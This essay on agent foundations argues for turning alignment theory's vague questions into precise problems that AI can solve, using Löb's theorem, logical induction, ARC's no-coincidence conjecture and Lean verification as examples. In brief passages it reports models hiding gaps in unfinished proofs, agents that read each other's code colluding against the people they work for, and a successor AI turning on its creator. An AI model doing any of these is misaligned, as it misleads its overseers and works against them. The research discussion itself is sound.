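# Stating the problems of alignment theory precisely now, for AI researchers to solve later

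## What agent foundations is, and what it means to state one of its problems precisely

Agent foundations is the search for a general, mostly mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason, choose and change themselves. An agent here is anything that acts to achieve goals, whether a person or a piece of software. The field is part of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Its researchers hope a good enough theory would let engineers reason about a very capable system before they build it.

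These researchers may have only a few years, or even less, before AI does most of the solving in theoretical work. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expect AI to start automating AI research within the next year or two, and they treat mathematics as a field where AI has already started automating research. A theorist who spends those years on one hard proof may finish it at about the time AI could find it in a week. Some alignment theorists therefore propose turning the field's vague questions into well-posed problems now and leaving the solving to AI. Whether that is sensible depends partly on the questions themselves, which are rather odd.

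### Agents inside the world they think about

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the field's open problems, starts with a character named Alexei who plays a video game. Alexei is outside the game, pressing buttons and seeing pixels in return. The game is in effect a function f from actions to results, so he can pick the action a for which f(a) is highest. He can model the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Existing theory describes agents like Alexei well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all of them. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it models.

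Emmy, the survey's other character, plays real life. She is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff. The standard account of learning, Bayesian reasoning, starts with a set of possible worlds and rules out those that contradict observation, but Emmy has no room to store even one of these worlds in full. She also has no function f. Her action is just another fact about the world, so it is unclear what it means for her to "choose" it over the others.

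The difficulty becomes clear when one tries to write the program. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the ten, then the probability of her taking the five is zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking the five divides by that zero. Adding a little uncertainty avoids the division by zero, but it doesn't make the answer sensible. For example, an agent who always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages her circuits will conclude that if she goes right, her circuits are damaged.

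The problem is worse for agents that reason by proof. Suppose an agent can read its own source code and that of its universe, which pays it whichever bill it takes, $5 or $10. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring it more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, not the $10 one would expect, for the following reason.

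1. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".
2. Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
3. That makes P true. The first half holds because the agent gets 5. The second half holds because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.
4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
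5. Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, states that whenever a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.
6. So P does have a proof, and the agent leaves the ten on the table.

Every step is valid, but the formal meaning of "if I took the ten" is not the hypothetical anyone intended. The survey lists finding the right formal meaning as an open problem.

Another question in the survey is how an agent that can improve itself, or build something cleverer than itself, should decide what to build. The agent has power over its successor because it picks the design, but the successor's far greater intelligence gives it power over the agent. People who build AI are in the first agent's position. The first agent needs a way to make sure that the successor will not use its intelligence against it. It is also unclear what it would mean for the successor to respect the goals of an agent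 that is slower, easy to manipulate and wrong about what the world consists of. Löb's theorem is an obstacle here too, because it makes it hard for a reasoning system to trust a more powerful one without inconsistency.

### Why the field lacks agreed definitions

Both questions use ordinary words ("choose", "trust", "goal") that have no mathematical definition the field accepts. Altair (2025), who works in the field, explains why in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. A mathematician derives theorems from axioms, which need not match anything in reality. A scientist starts from something observed and looks for a theory that predicts it. Agent foundations researchers also want to understand something real, but they use almost nothing except mathematics, and the powerful agents they study do not exist yet. Altair writes that they are still working out which mathematical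 objects are the right ones. He spends his days reading mathematics books, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and he cannot think of an experiment that would help.

Agent foundations therefore lacks the usual checks on definitions. In pure mathematics, a definition is legitimate if it is consistent, and in physics a bad definition sooner or later produces a bad prediction. A bad definition of an agent can last a long time because it is elegant. Altair's hope rests on the precedent of computation. Once Alan Turing and others had the right definition of it, people could work out a great deal of the theory without checking it against machines.

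One reader of Altair's essay objected that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises nicely. The reader also argued that humans and present-day AI models are agents of a sort and can be tested, so if a theory makes no predictions about either, there is little reason to believe it about a superintelligence. Another commenter replied with a list of concepts that people developed largely by thinking, from Galileo's instantaneous velocity to Turing machines. These precedents show that this approach can work, but they are little evidence of how likely it is to work in agent foundations. For now, researchers in the field choose among definitions mostly by their own judgement.

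### Four stages of theoretical work

Turing's 1936 paper illustrates the separate steps of theoretical work. Mathematicians had talked for years about "mechanical procedures" without being able to say exactly what one was. This was a confusion, meaning a question whose basic concepts are still so unclear that nobody can say what would count as an answer. Noticing a confusion takes work, because a familiar word can hide it. Turing then chose to define a mechanical procedure as one that can be carried out by an idealised machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. This definition allowed him to state a problem precisely: is there one such machine that can determine, for every other, whether it will ever print a given symbol? He solved the problem by proving that there is no such machine.

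Under this strategy, people notice a confusion, choose definitions and state a problem, and AI solves it. "Formulation" here means both the work that leads from a confusion to a problem someone can solve and the product of that work.

The division follows a common view of where machines are weakest. The founders of Resolution, a new alignment organisation, write in their launch post that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They say that knowing which theorems are worth proving is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through long experience and close mentorship, and that current models have less of it than the best researchers. They expect machines to acquire it eventually.

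In practice the stages overlap. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, models its approach on cryptography, where definitions and constructions developed together. A new protocol could reveal the right concept, and an impossibility result could show that a problem needed restating. In agent foundations, a theorist often learns what is wrong with a definition only when somebody proves something unwelcome from it, as with the agent that takes the five. If AI does the proving, people will still have to examine the results and sometimes start again.

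### Crisp problems and faithful ones

A crisp problem has defined terms and a stated test for success, so that someone who does not share its motivation can solve it and others can check the solution. A practical way to tell whether a problem is crisp is to ask whether a competent outsider, such as a number theorist who has never heard of alignment, could solve it and know that she had.

The Riemann hypothesis passes easily. It states that the zeros of the zeta function lie only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of code that he had developed with the company's model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations certified it within a day, although the Fields medallist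 James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. People could know that the problem was solved without understanding the proof. For at least some problems stated this precisely, the AI solver that the strategy waits for now exists.

"How should Emmy compare her options?" fails the test, because the outsider would first have to ask what makes a comparison good. But the proof-searching agent's behaviour is precisely defined by its source code, and we can use Löb's theorem to prove what it does.

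But it is easy to state a problem precisely if it doesn't have to be the right problem. Suppose a theorist asks for a proof-searching agent that takes the ten in this universe. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that would meet this request. It searches for proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest proofs first, and then takes the better action. It is very easy to prove that the ten yields 10, so the agent takes the ten. But if the universe is replaced with one that behaves identically but is harder to predict, that proof gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, and the agent can go wrong again. The solver has met the specification without resolving the confusion behind it.

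A faithful formulation is a precise problem whose solution would answer the informal question that prompted it. For example, cryptographers want a coded message to give nothing away. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali turned this into a definition, which says roughly that if an eavesdropper with limited computing power picks two messages and sees the encryption of one, they cannot guess which it was noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Any mathematician can work on that, and a scheme that satisfies it does give such an eavesdropper nothing. Cryptographers later had to strengthen the definition for attackers who can also obtain decryptions of other messages, so the original was faithful only for a particular kind of attacker. Nobody could have judged that from the definition alone, because it depends on what the secrecy was for.

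### What Lean checks

Much of the confidence in machine-made mathematics comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that the kernel exists in several independently written versions, so a single bug is unlikely to make them all accept an invalid proof. As Lee (2026) specifies in *(auto)formalization, but why*, the guarantee covers the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions used. It does not guarantee that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for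 all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A formal statement that is true but not the one intended is harder to catch than a false one, because its proof can compile. Someone has to read the statement to find the error, and that can be a great deal of work. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed just to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though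 OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

A formal proof can also differ from the informal argument it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written solution of a famous problem about fluid flow with the accompanying Lean proof, and finds that the two do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code captures a solution, but a different one from the written solution.

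Most of these worries did not apply to the Riemann proof because Mathlib, Lean's human-checked library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that the checkers could compare with the one in the proof. Agent foundations has no such reference statement for "choosing well" or "trusting a successor". Even if it had one, a definition of trust could be translated perfectly into Lean and still be wrong, and every theorem about it would compile anyway.

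### Who could try it

Resolution is the organisation best placed to test the strategy. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it, and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus is the other senior scientist among the founders. They plan to make a range of theoretical and empirical bets and use AI heavily, arguing that theory permits more automation. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

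In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder. Of this, $108 million is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Pirate Wires' *resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive described the grant as the funder's largest for technical AI safety so far. By August the organisation had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to a recruitment notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

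Its agent foundations team consists of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes the work as a continuation of what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the field began, used to do. Current projects study what concepts are, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. The team has not adopted the strategy as such. Gillen wants theory that lets people ask "different and more precise questions" about superintelligent systems, which amounts to stating problems precisely. But he is unsure how much AI will speed the work up, and he doubts that it will be of much use if superintelligence comes soon.

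RESI is a second candidate, with a different background. Its founders are Goldwasser, her fellow cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secrecy, starting with rigorous definitions of "safe". They intend to use frontier models throughout, for generating ideas and stress-testing definitions as well as for proofs, so AI would do some of the work that the strategy reserves for people.

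## Three confusions at different stages of being stated precisely

Alignment theorists have stated and solved a question about uncertainty in mathematics. They have stated a question about unexplained coincidences and left it open for anyone to solve. They have been asking since at least 2019 whether capable systems must be built like agents, but they still cannot state that question precisely. These cases give some idea of what stating a problem precisely involves and how much of the total work it takes up.

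### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within some fixed distance of each other, it seemed reasonable to become more confident in the conjecture, but it was unclear how much more.

Standard probability theory cannot answer this, because it doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1+1=2" logically implies that it is, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of any statement that implies it. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, even without calculating it. I. J. Good pointed out this problem in 1950.

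*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) notes that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers had instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects seventeen of them. For example, a reasoner who cannot predict the distant digits of π should assign about 10% probability to the claim that a particular one is a 7. She should not be certain of anything without a proof, and she should expect her later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones.

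Such a list is not yet a precise problem, because most of its items are in ordinary language and some of them conflict. For example, Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that as a reasoner checks more and more cases of a universal claim, her confidence in it should approach certainty. No computable method can do that and also be logically consistent in the limit, so researchers have to give up one of the two properties, and Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's.

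The property they built on concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money however things turn out. A classic argument for the laws of probability is that a reasoner who breaks them can be led to accept a Dutch book. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard in mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can take her money. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues found one by limiting the bookmaker's computing power.

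The setup is a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner publishes prices, which are her probabilities, and she must buy and sell at them. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences over time. A trader is "efficiently computable" if the number of steps it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

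Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and the theorem prover proves this sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. After nine days it has paid $4.50, the most it ever stands to lose, for shares that could still be worthless as far as anyone has proved. On day 10 it owns ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10, and it gains another 50 cents every day from then on.

To define exploitation exactly, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's cash and shares on every day, under every assignment of "true" and "false" that elementary logic still allows given the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

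The definition covers every consistent assignment because some sentences are never proved or refuted. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, paying $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the portfolio is worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment, although none of the shares ever pays out. A reasoner who kept offering those prices would fail the criterion.

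This one requirement has surprisingly many consequences. If the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, so prices must settle. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, the reasoner learns to be nearly certain of that pattern long before the runs finish. The criterion was designed to meet only two of the seventeen properties, computability and resistance to exploitation, but ten others provably follow from it.

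### How much of this was the algorithm

The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. In outline, it goes through a list of all efficient traders and combines more of them each day into one large trader. It then finds and publishes prices at which the large trader would not buy or sell anything.

Without a further restriction, such prices might not exist. Consider a sentence that amounts to "my price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents it is true and worth a dollar, but at 50 cents it is false and worthless. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above trades at every price. The definition of a trader therefore requires its orders to vary continuously with prices, so if it buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. This can be read as saying that traders see prices only to finite precision. But the definition includes the condition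 largely because the construction needs it, which suggests that the criterion and the algorithm were developed together.

I would not have guessed how the paper divides its pages.

The paper states the criterion in about seven pages and constructs the algorithm in about nine. Another twenty-eight pages set out what follows from the criterion, and more than forty pages of the appendix prove these results, so most of the paper is evidence that the criterion is the right one. The results hold for any reasoner that meets the criterion, whatever algorithm it uses. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, acknowledges that the way this algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

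On this evidence, finding the criterion was most of the achievement. But the algorithm also mattered. An earlier proposal by Marcus Hutter and others had attractive properties but turned out to have no computable approximation, and the new criterion might have had the same problem until somebody exhibited a reasoner that met it.

The solution is also partial. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and it provides no way to decide what is worth thinking about. They leave open how well it handles questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. The criterion constrains only the long run, because a reasoner who misprices sentences on a finite number of days can lose only a finite amount. It therefore does not determine the right probability for a given sentence on a given day, so Zhang's readers still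 do not know how much more confident to be.

### Coincidences that ought to have an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory group, started from the question of how to explain a neural network's behaviour. *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* gives the aim as formalising such explanations, so that people can tell when a new input may lead to anomalous behaviour. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network does, and ARC wants an account of the internal structure that produces this result, even if no human could follow the account.

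Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believed that such an account always exists. Other researchers disagreed, and neither side had a good way to argue about it. In 2025 Eric Neyman published a precise version of the belief in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

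ARC went through several versions before this one. According to the forum copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the group began with graphs that contain far more triangles than chance would produce. The principle held for these graphs, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Two other researchers extended the result to polygons. ARC concluded that graphs were too simple and moved on to circuits, which compute with bits.

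The next candidate for an outrageous coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. This failed because a checker could try a few random inputs without needing an explanation. ARC then considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling works less well here, because an exception can be too rare to find. But ordinary random circuits do not behave like random functions. In some natural arrangements, most of them give the same output for every input, so never outputting all zeros may not be a coincidence.

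The published version uses reversible circuits, in which every gate is reversible and different inputs therefore always have different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives C and an advice string s and meets two conditions:

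- For every C with property P(C), there is an s, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, s) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such s.

A random circuit here can have n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and is drawn from the 8! reversible functions on three bits. The advice string serves as the explanation. Every circuit with the strange property must have an explanation that V accepts, and a typical random circuit must have none that V accepts.

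### Why a random circuit almost never has the property

Fixing the last n bits of the input as zeros leaves 2n bits free, so there are 2²ⁿ inputs to consider. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation (a random reshuffling of all the strings), each of these inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The expected number that do is 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ. The probability that none do is roughly

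(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in twenty zeros, and around a million of them should have outputs that also end in twenty zeros. The chance that none of the trillion does is about 1 in 10^455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits of the size described above, so by this estimate we would not expect even one to have the property by luck.

Yet some circuits do have the property. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, which is that it turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is in effect that every circuit with the property has it for some reason, and that V can check that reason.

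The calculation depends on treating random reversible circuits as random permutations. Gowers conjectured that no efficient test can tell the two apart, and *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026) describes this conjecture as still wide open. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is easy to solve. A 2004 conjecture was hoped to provide a shortcut. It said that if repeated simple steps make the outputs of any four inputs look almost independent, the result passes every efficient test. That was refuted for ordinary circuits in 2025, and Dujmovic and colleagues have now refuted the quantum version.

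A weaker fact is enough to show the property is rare, at least for one layout of gates. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) proves that random circuits of modest depth, with gates in a fixed brick-like pattern, make the outputs of any k inputs almost independent. Taking k = 2 gives the variance of the number of outputs that end in n zeros. For n = 20 the mean is about a million and the standard deviation about a thousand, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of getting none is at most about one in a million. This bound is far weaker than the heuristic estimate, but much less than 1%.

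### Why 99%, and whether anyone has settled it

To prove that a circuit lacks the property, one only has to show an input that violates it. Proving that no such input exists seems much harder. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that if every "yes" answer to a yes-or-no problem has a short proof, every "no" answer does too. Most complexity theorists and ARC think that is false.

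The 99% figure makes V's task easier by letting it accept some circuits that only might have the property. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking the property, so the probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. V can accept all such circuits because they ignore n of their bits, which random circuits hardly ever do. A reader of the forum copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle* asked why the figure was 99%. Neyman replied that it was a somewhat lazy way to avoid complications, and that "all but an exponentially small fraction" would probably do as well.

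Nobody, human or AI, appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argues that with one extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms, but it does not show whether any of them is true. ARC tested small circuits that have the property and found an obvious structural reason for it, but this may not hold for large circuits.

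We can infer little from the silence about how good the available solvers are. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because there may be no way to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Refuting the conjecture would settle a major open problem by proving that NP and coNP differ, since NP = coNP would make the conjecture true as long as the property is rare. The more realistic task for an AI is to find a particular V that seems to work, and people would then have to judge whether it does.

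The conjecture also does not fully capture the aim behind it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that V might succeed with advice strings that do not describe any structure, in which case the conjecture would be true for an unsatisfying reason. The conjecture requires only that these strings exist, while ARC would need to find them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, warns that someone could in principle scramble a network so thoroughly that its finished weights reveal nothing useful. ARC therefore hopes to record structure as it forms during training, a step the conjecture does not include.

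ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had stopped working on it directly by the time it was published. It now works mainly on a different principle, that for any type of network, some method can estimate average behaviour from the weights at least as well as running samples does. ARC's plan still includes the belief that surprising behaviour has a structural reason, but the same account says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that type.

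### Must a capable system be built like an agent?

*Agent structure problem*, by the agent foundations group Dovetail, conjectures that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Dovetail calls this conjecture pre-formal. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post on the idea in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on his own version.

The question matters because behaviour is much easier to observe than structure. Developers train a system until it performs well, without knowing how it does so. If good performance across many environments implied an agent inside, they could put a bound on how agentic a system is by testing it. If it did not, there might be very capable systems that are not agents, and these might be safer to build. Either answer would be useful, but the question is not yet precise enough to have one. A precise version needs at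 least the following definitions:

- the collection of systems it covers, such as all computer programs or all networks below some size
- the environments, and how much each one counts
- good performance, whether on average or in the worst case, and how good it has to be
- agent structure itself
- how closely a messy real system must match that structure
- "probably", which requires a way of weighting the systems that perform well

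The choice of definition can reverse the answer, as in the game of Nim. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. Each starting position counts as an environment, and good performance means winning whenever a win is possible.

One program that performs well is a planner. It has a model of the rules and the goal of taking the last object, and it searches possible sequences of moves. Another program never looks ahead. It writes the pile sizes in binary and moves so that every column contains an even number of ones. From piles of 3, 4 and 5, it takes two objects from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. This rule wins from every position where winning is possible.

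If agent structure means that the program contains a model, a goal and a search that uses them both, the answer is no, because the binary rule plays perfectly without them. If it means only that some planner could have chosen the same moves, the answer is yes, but the proof is trivial, since a perfect planner could have made any perfect player's moves. Because this second definition covers only the moves and not what is inside the program, it does not distinguish a planner, which could pursue a different goal if given one, from a rule that can only play Nim.

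One could keep the definition in terms of internal parts and widen the environments to include every game with a short rulebook. The binary rule would then fail most of the time. But a huge table of correct moves would still do well without planning. For three piles of up to 1,000 objects, such a table already has about a billion entries. The theorist must therefore also limit the size of programs or give large ones very little weight. Perhaps only planners are both small enough and good enough at all the games. Whether this is true is closer to what people wanted to know, and the answer depends on choices about environments and program size that were not part of the original question.

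Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges that its problems lack well-defined success criteria, and says the task is to find definitions people come to agree on. Dovetail also suggests that a proof of the conjecture would be fairly strong evidence that its definition of an agent is natural. The Nim example is a reason for caution, because the definition that made the proof easiest was also the least informative.

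### Where the labour lies

The final proof was not the main work in any of these cases. Sixty-six years passed between Good's remark and the logical induction criterion, but the paper that introduced the criterion also gave an algorithm that satisfies it. The 66 years overstate the effort, since few people were working on the problem for most of that time.

Problems in other fields can stay unsolved long after they are stated precisely. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians still had no proof 150 years later. Even for alignment theory, three examples are too few to show what is typical, and one of them is well known because it succeeded.

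These cases do show that choosing definitions involves solving many small problems. Theorists learned which properties of a good reasoner to give up by proving that some of them conflict. ARC moved on from triangles after proving the principle for them, and from circuits that always output 1 after noticing that sampling was enough. AI could have done much of this, and probably faster. But it could not have learned from the problem statement why a solution was unsatisfactory. A solver asked for a verifier for circuits that always output 1 could have correctly returned the sampling method, and someone who knew that the goal was to explain neural networks would still have had to reject it. Theorists who follow the strategy would therefore want AI's help well before they have a finished problem to hand over.

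## The case for stating the problems now

Even if choosing definitions is most of the work, it doesn't follow that people should do it now. They could prove theorems instead, or wait for AI that can help with both. The arguments for starting now rest on different assumptions about what AI will be bad at, how company leaders make decisions and how much time is left.

### When solving stops being the hard part

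*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, posted in December 2024 by an undergraduate writing as lunatic_at_large, argues that theory could gain more than any other kind of alignment research from a sudden jump in AI ability. The usual view in AI safety was that theory is promising if there are decades left and less relevant if there are only a few years. Lean proofs are ideal training material because a checker either accepts or rejects them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, had already reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with some caveats. lunatic_at_large therefore expected a period in which anyone could put questions to the equivalent of an outstanding PhD student, while AI was still comparatively poor at planning long projects. Progress would then depend on having good questions to ask.

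In the post, lunatic_at_large wrote that theorists had two to three months to prepare, and advised them to agree on formal definitions of the quantities they study but not to spend time formalising proofs they already had. Each researcher should write down 100 to 1,000 questions, to avoid wasting the first week or two after a new model's release deciding what to ask. They should also insist on formal verification of every result, because most models of the time hid or played down the gaps in proofs they couldn't finish, and lunatic_at_large expected better models to hide them better.

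The forecast was about a year too early. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by the start of 2026, shock at AI's power had turned into something like wonder. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, for example on the unit distance problem.

The other half of the forecast, that AI would still be poor at long projects, looks weaker. Resolution's founders date rapid improvement in coding agents to late 2025, slightly before the progress in research mathematics that impressed them. The argument works only if AI is much worse at posing questions than at answering them, and stays that way long enough for people to use the questions they have prepared. If AI gains both abilities at nearly the same time, preparing questions in advance saves a few weeks at most.

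Some mathematicians see this shift in their own work. OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) summarises a talk by Terence Tao, who expects the scarce skill to become choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result. By September Tao was worried about the supply of problems. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has reached its potential. That is a loss for a mathematician who cares about what she would have learned by working on the problem herself, but an alignment theorist who mainly needs the answer might welcome it.

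Donald Hobson had earlier proposed a similar division of labour. People would type in definitions, down to the axioms of set theory, and a model would supply every proof. Since programs are mathematical objects, people could also ask it for short programs that solve a toy problem and about which many short theorems can be proved. But someone would also have to tell the model which theorems are interesting, because many short theorems are worthless. Hobson suggested ignoring those that hold for trivial programs, take only a few lines to prove, or are so obvious that a model a tenth of the size could prove them.

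### What became of the question bank

A reader of *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* asked what the question bank looked like. The author, lunatic_at_large, replied that the bank didn't exist because the language for asking the questions didn't exist either. After a few weeks of learning Lean, lunatic_at_large had found that nobody had formalised most of the necessary objects, such as probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (the stable outcomes of a game). A project to formalise them soon became too big for one undergraduate, and the winter break was over.

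Pure mathematics was better prepared than alignment theory. In 2025, as *Scaling the mathematics open problem benchmark* recounts, Google DeepMind launched a public collection of open problems stated in Lean. The collection could build on the definitions already in Mathlib, although one of its official goals is to show which definitions are still missing.

Alignment researchers have mostly listed open problems in ordinary language. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, asked for problems to present at an alignment theory conference and had already received technical and conceptual questions from ARC. The Alignment Project, a funding programme of the UK AISI, publishes subproblems for outside researchers. One is whether we can predict how sensitive a network's weights are to its training data, given a model of how training proceeds. This is much more definite than "understand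 training", but a researcher still has to choose the model and decide what counts as a good prediction.

The nearest thing to the question bank is *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026), which invites mathematicians with no experience of the field to work on numbered open problems, with a larger collection in a public repository. The first problem comes from game theory. Two programs that can read each other's source code play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

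Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself, which makes φ true. The formal system in which they search can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. This is the same theorem that made an agent leave ten dollars on the table, but here it leads to the outcome everyone wanted.

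In this argument, FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. A bounded FairBot searches only proofs of up to k symbols, and two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Levine asks how large k must be. More exactly, if a system has an n-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P", Levine wants the smallest upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of P, as a function of n and the length of P. Given a polynomial bound with explicit constants, programmers could work out how much proof search this kind of cooperation requires.

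The problem is precise enough that a logician could solve it without caring about AI. It is less clear how much a solution would help with alignment. As Levine notes, AI agents that can read each other's code could also use that ability to collude against the people they work for. The bound would apply to collusion too.

Levine's repository also complicates the argument that posing questions is the scarce skill. In a comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post, Levine explains that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of the repository's open problems. Only a few of those problems may matter. The scarce skill may then be picking them out, and people can't finish doing that before the problems have been written.

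Formal verification does not help pick them out. In *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, Zarncke (2026) tried to reduce each open problem in alignment to a proposition that is true or false, with an AI model helping to write the Lean code. One of the proved theorems is about debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. It shows that a judge who makes a single mistake can certify a false claim. A reader who checked the code pointed out that the proof consists of just one example, in which the verdict is wrong because the judge is wrong. Zarncke conceded that this was trivial, but said it was enough to refute the claim that debate always certifies the truth.

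### Proof as a filter on machine research

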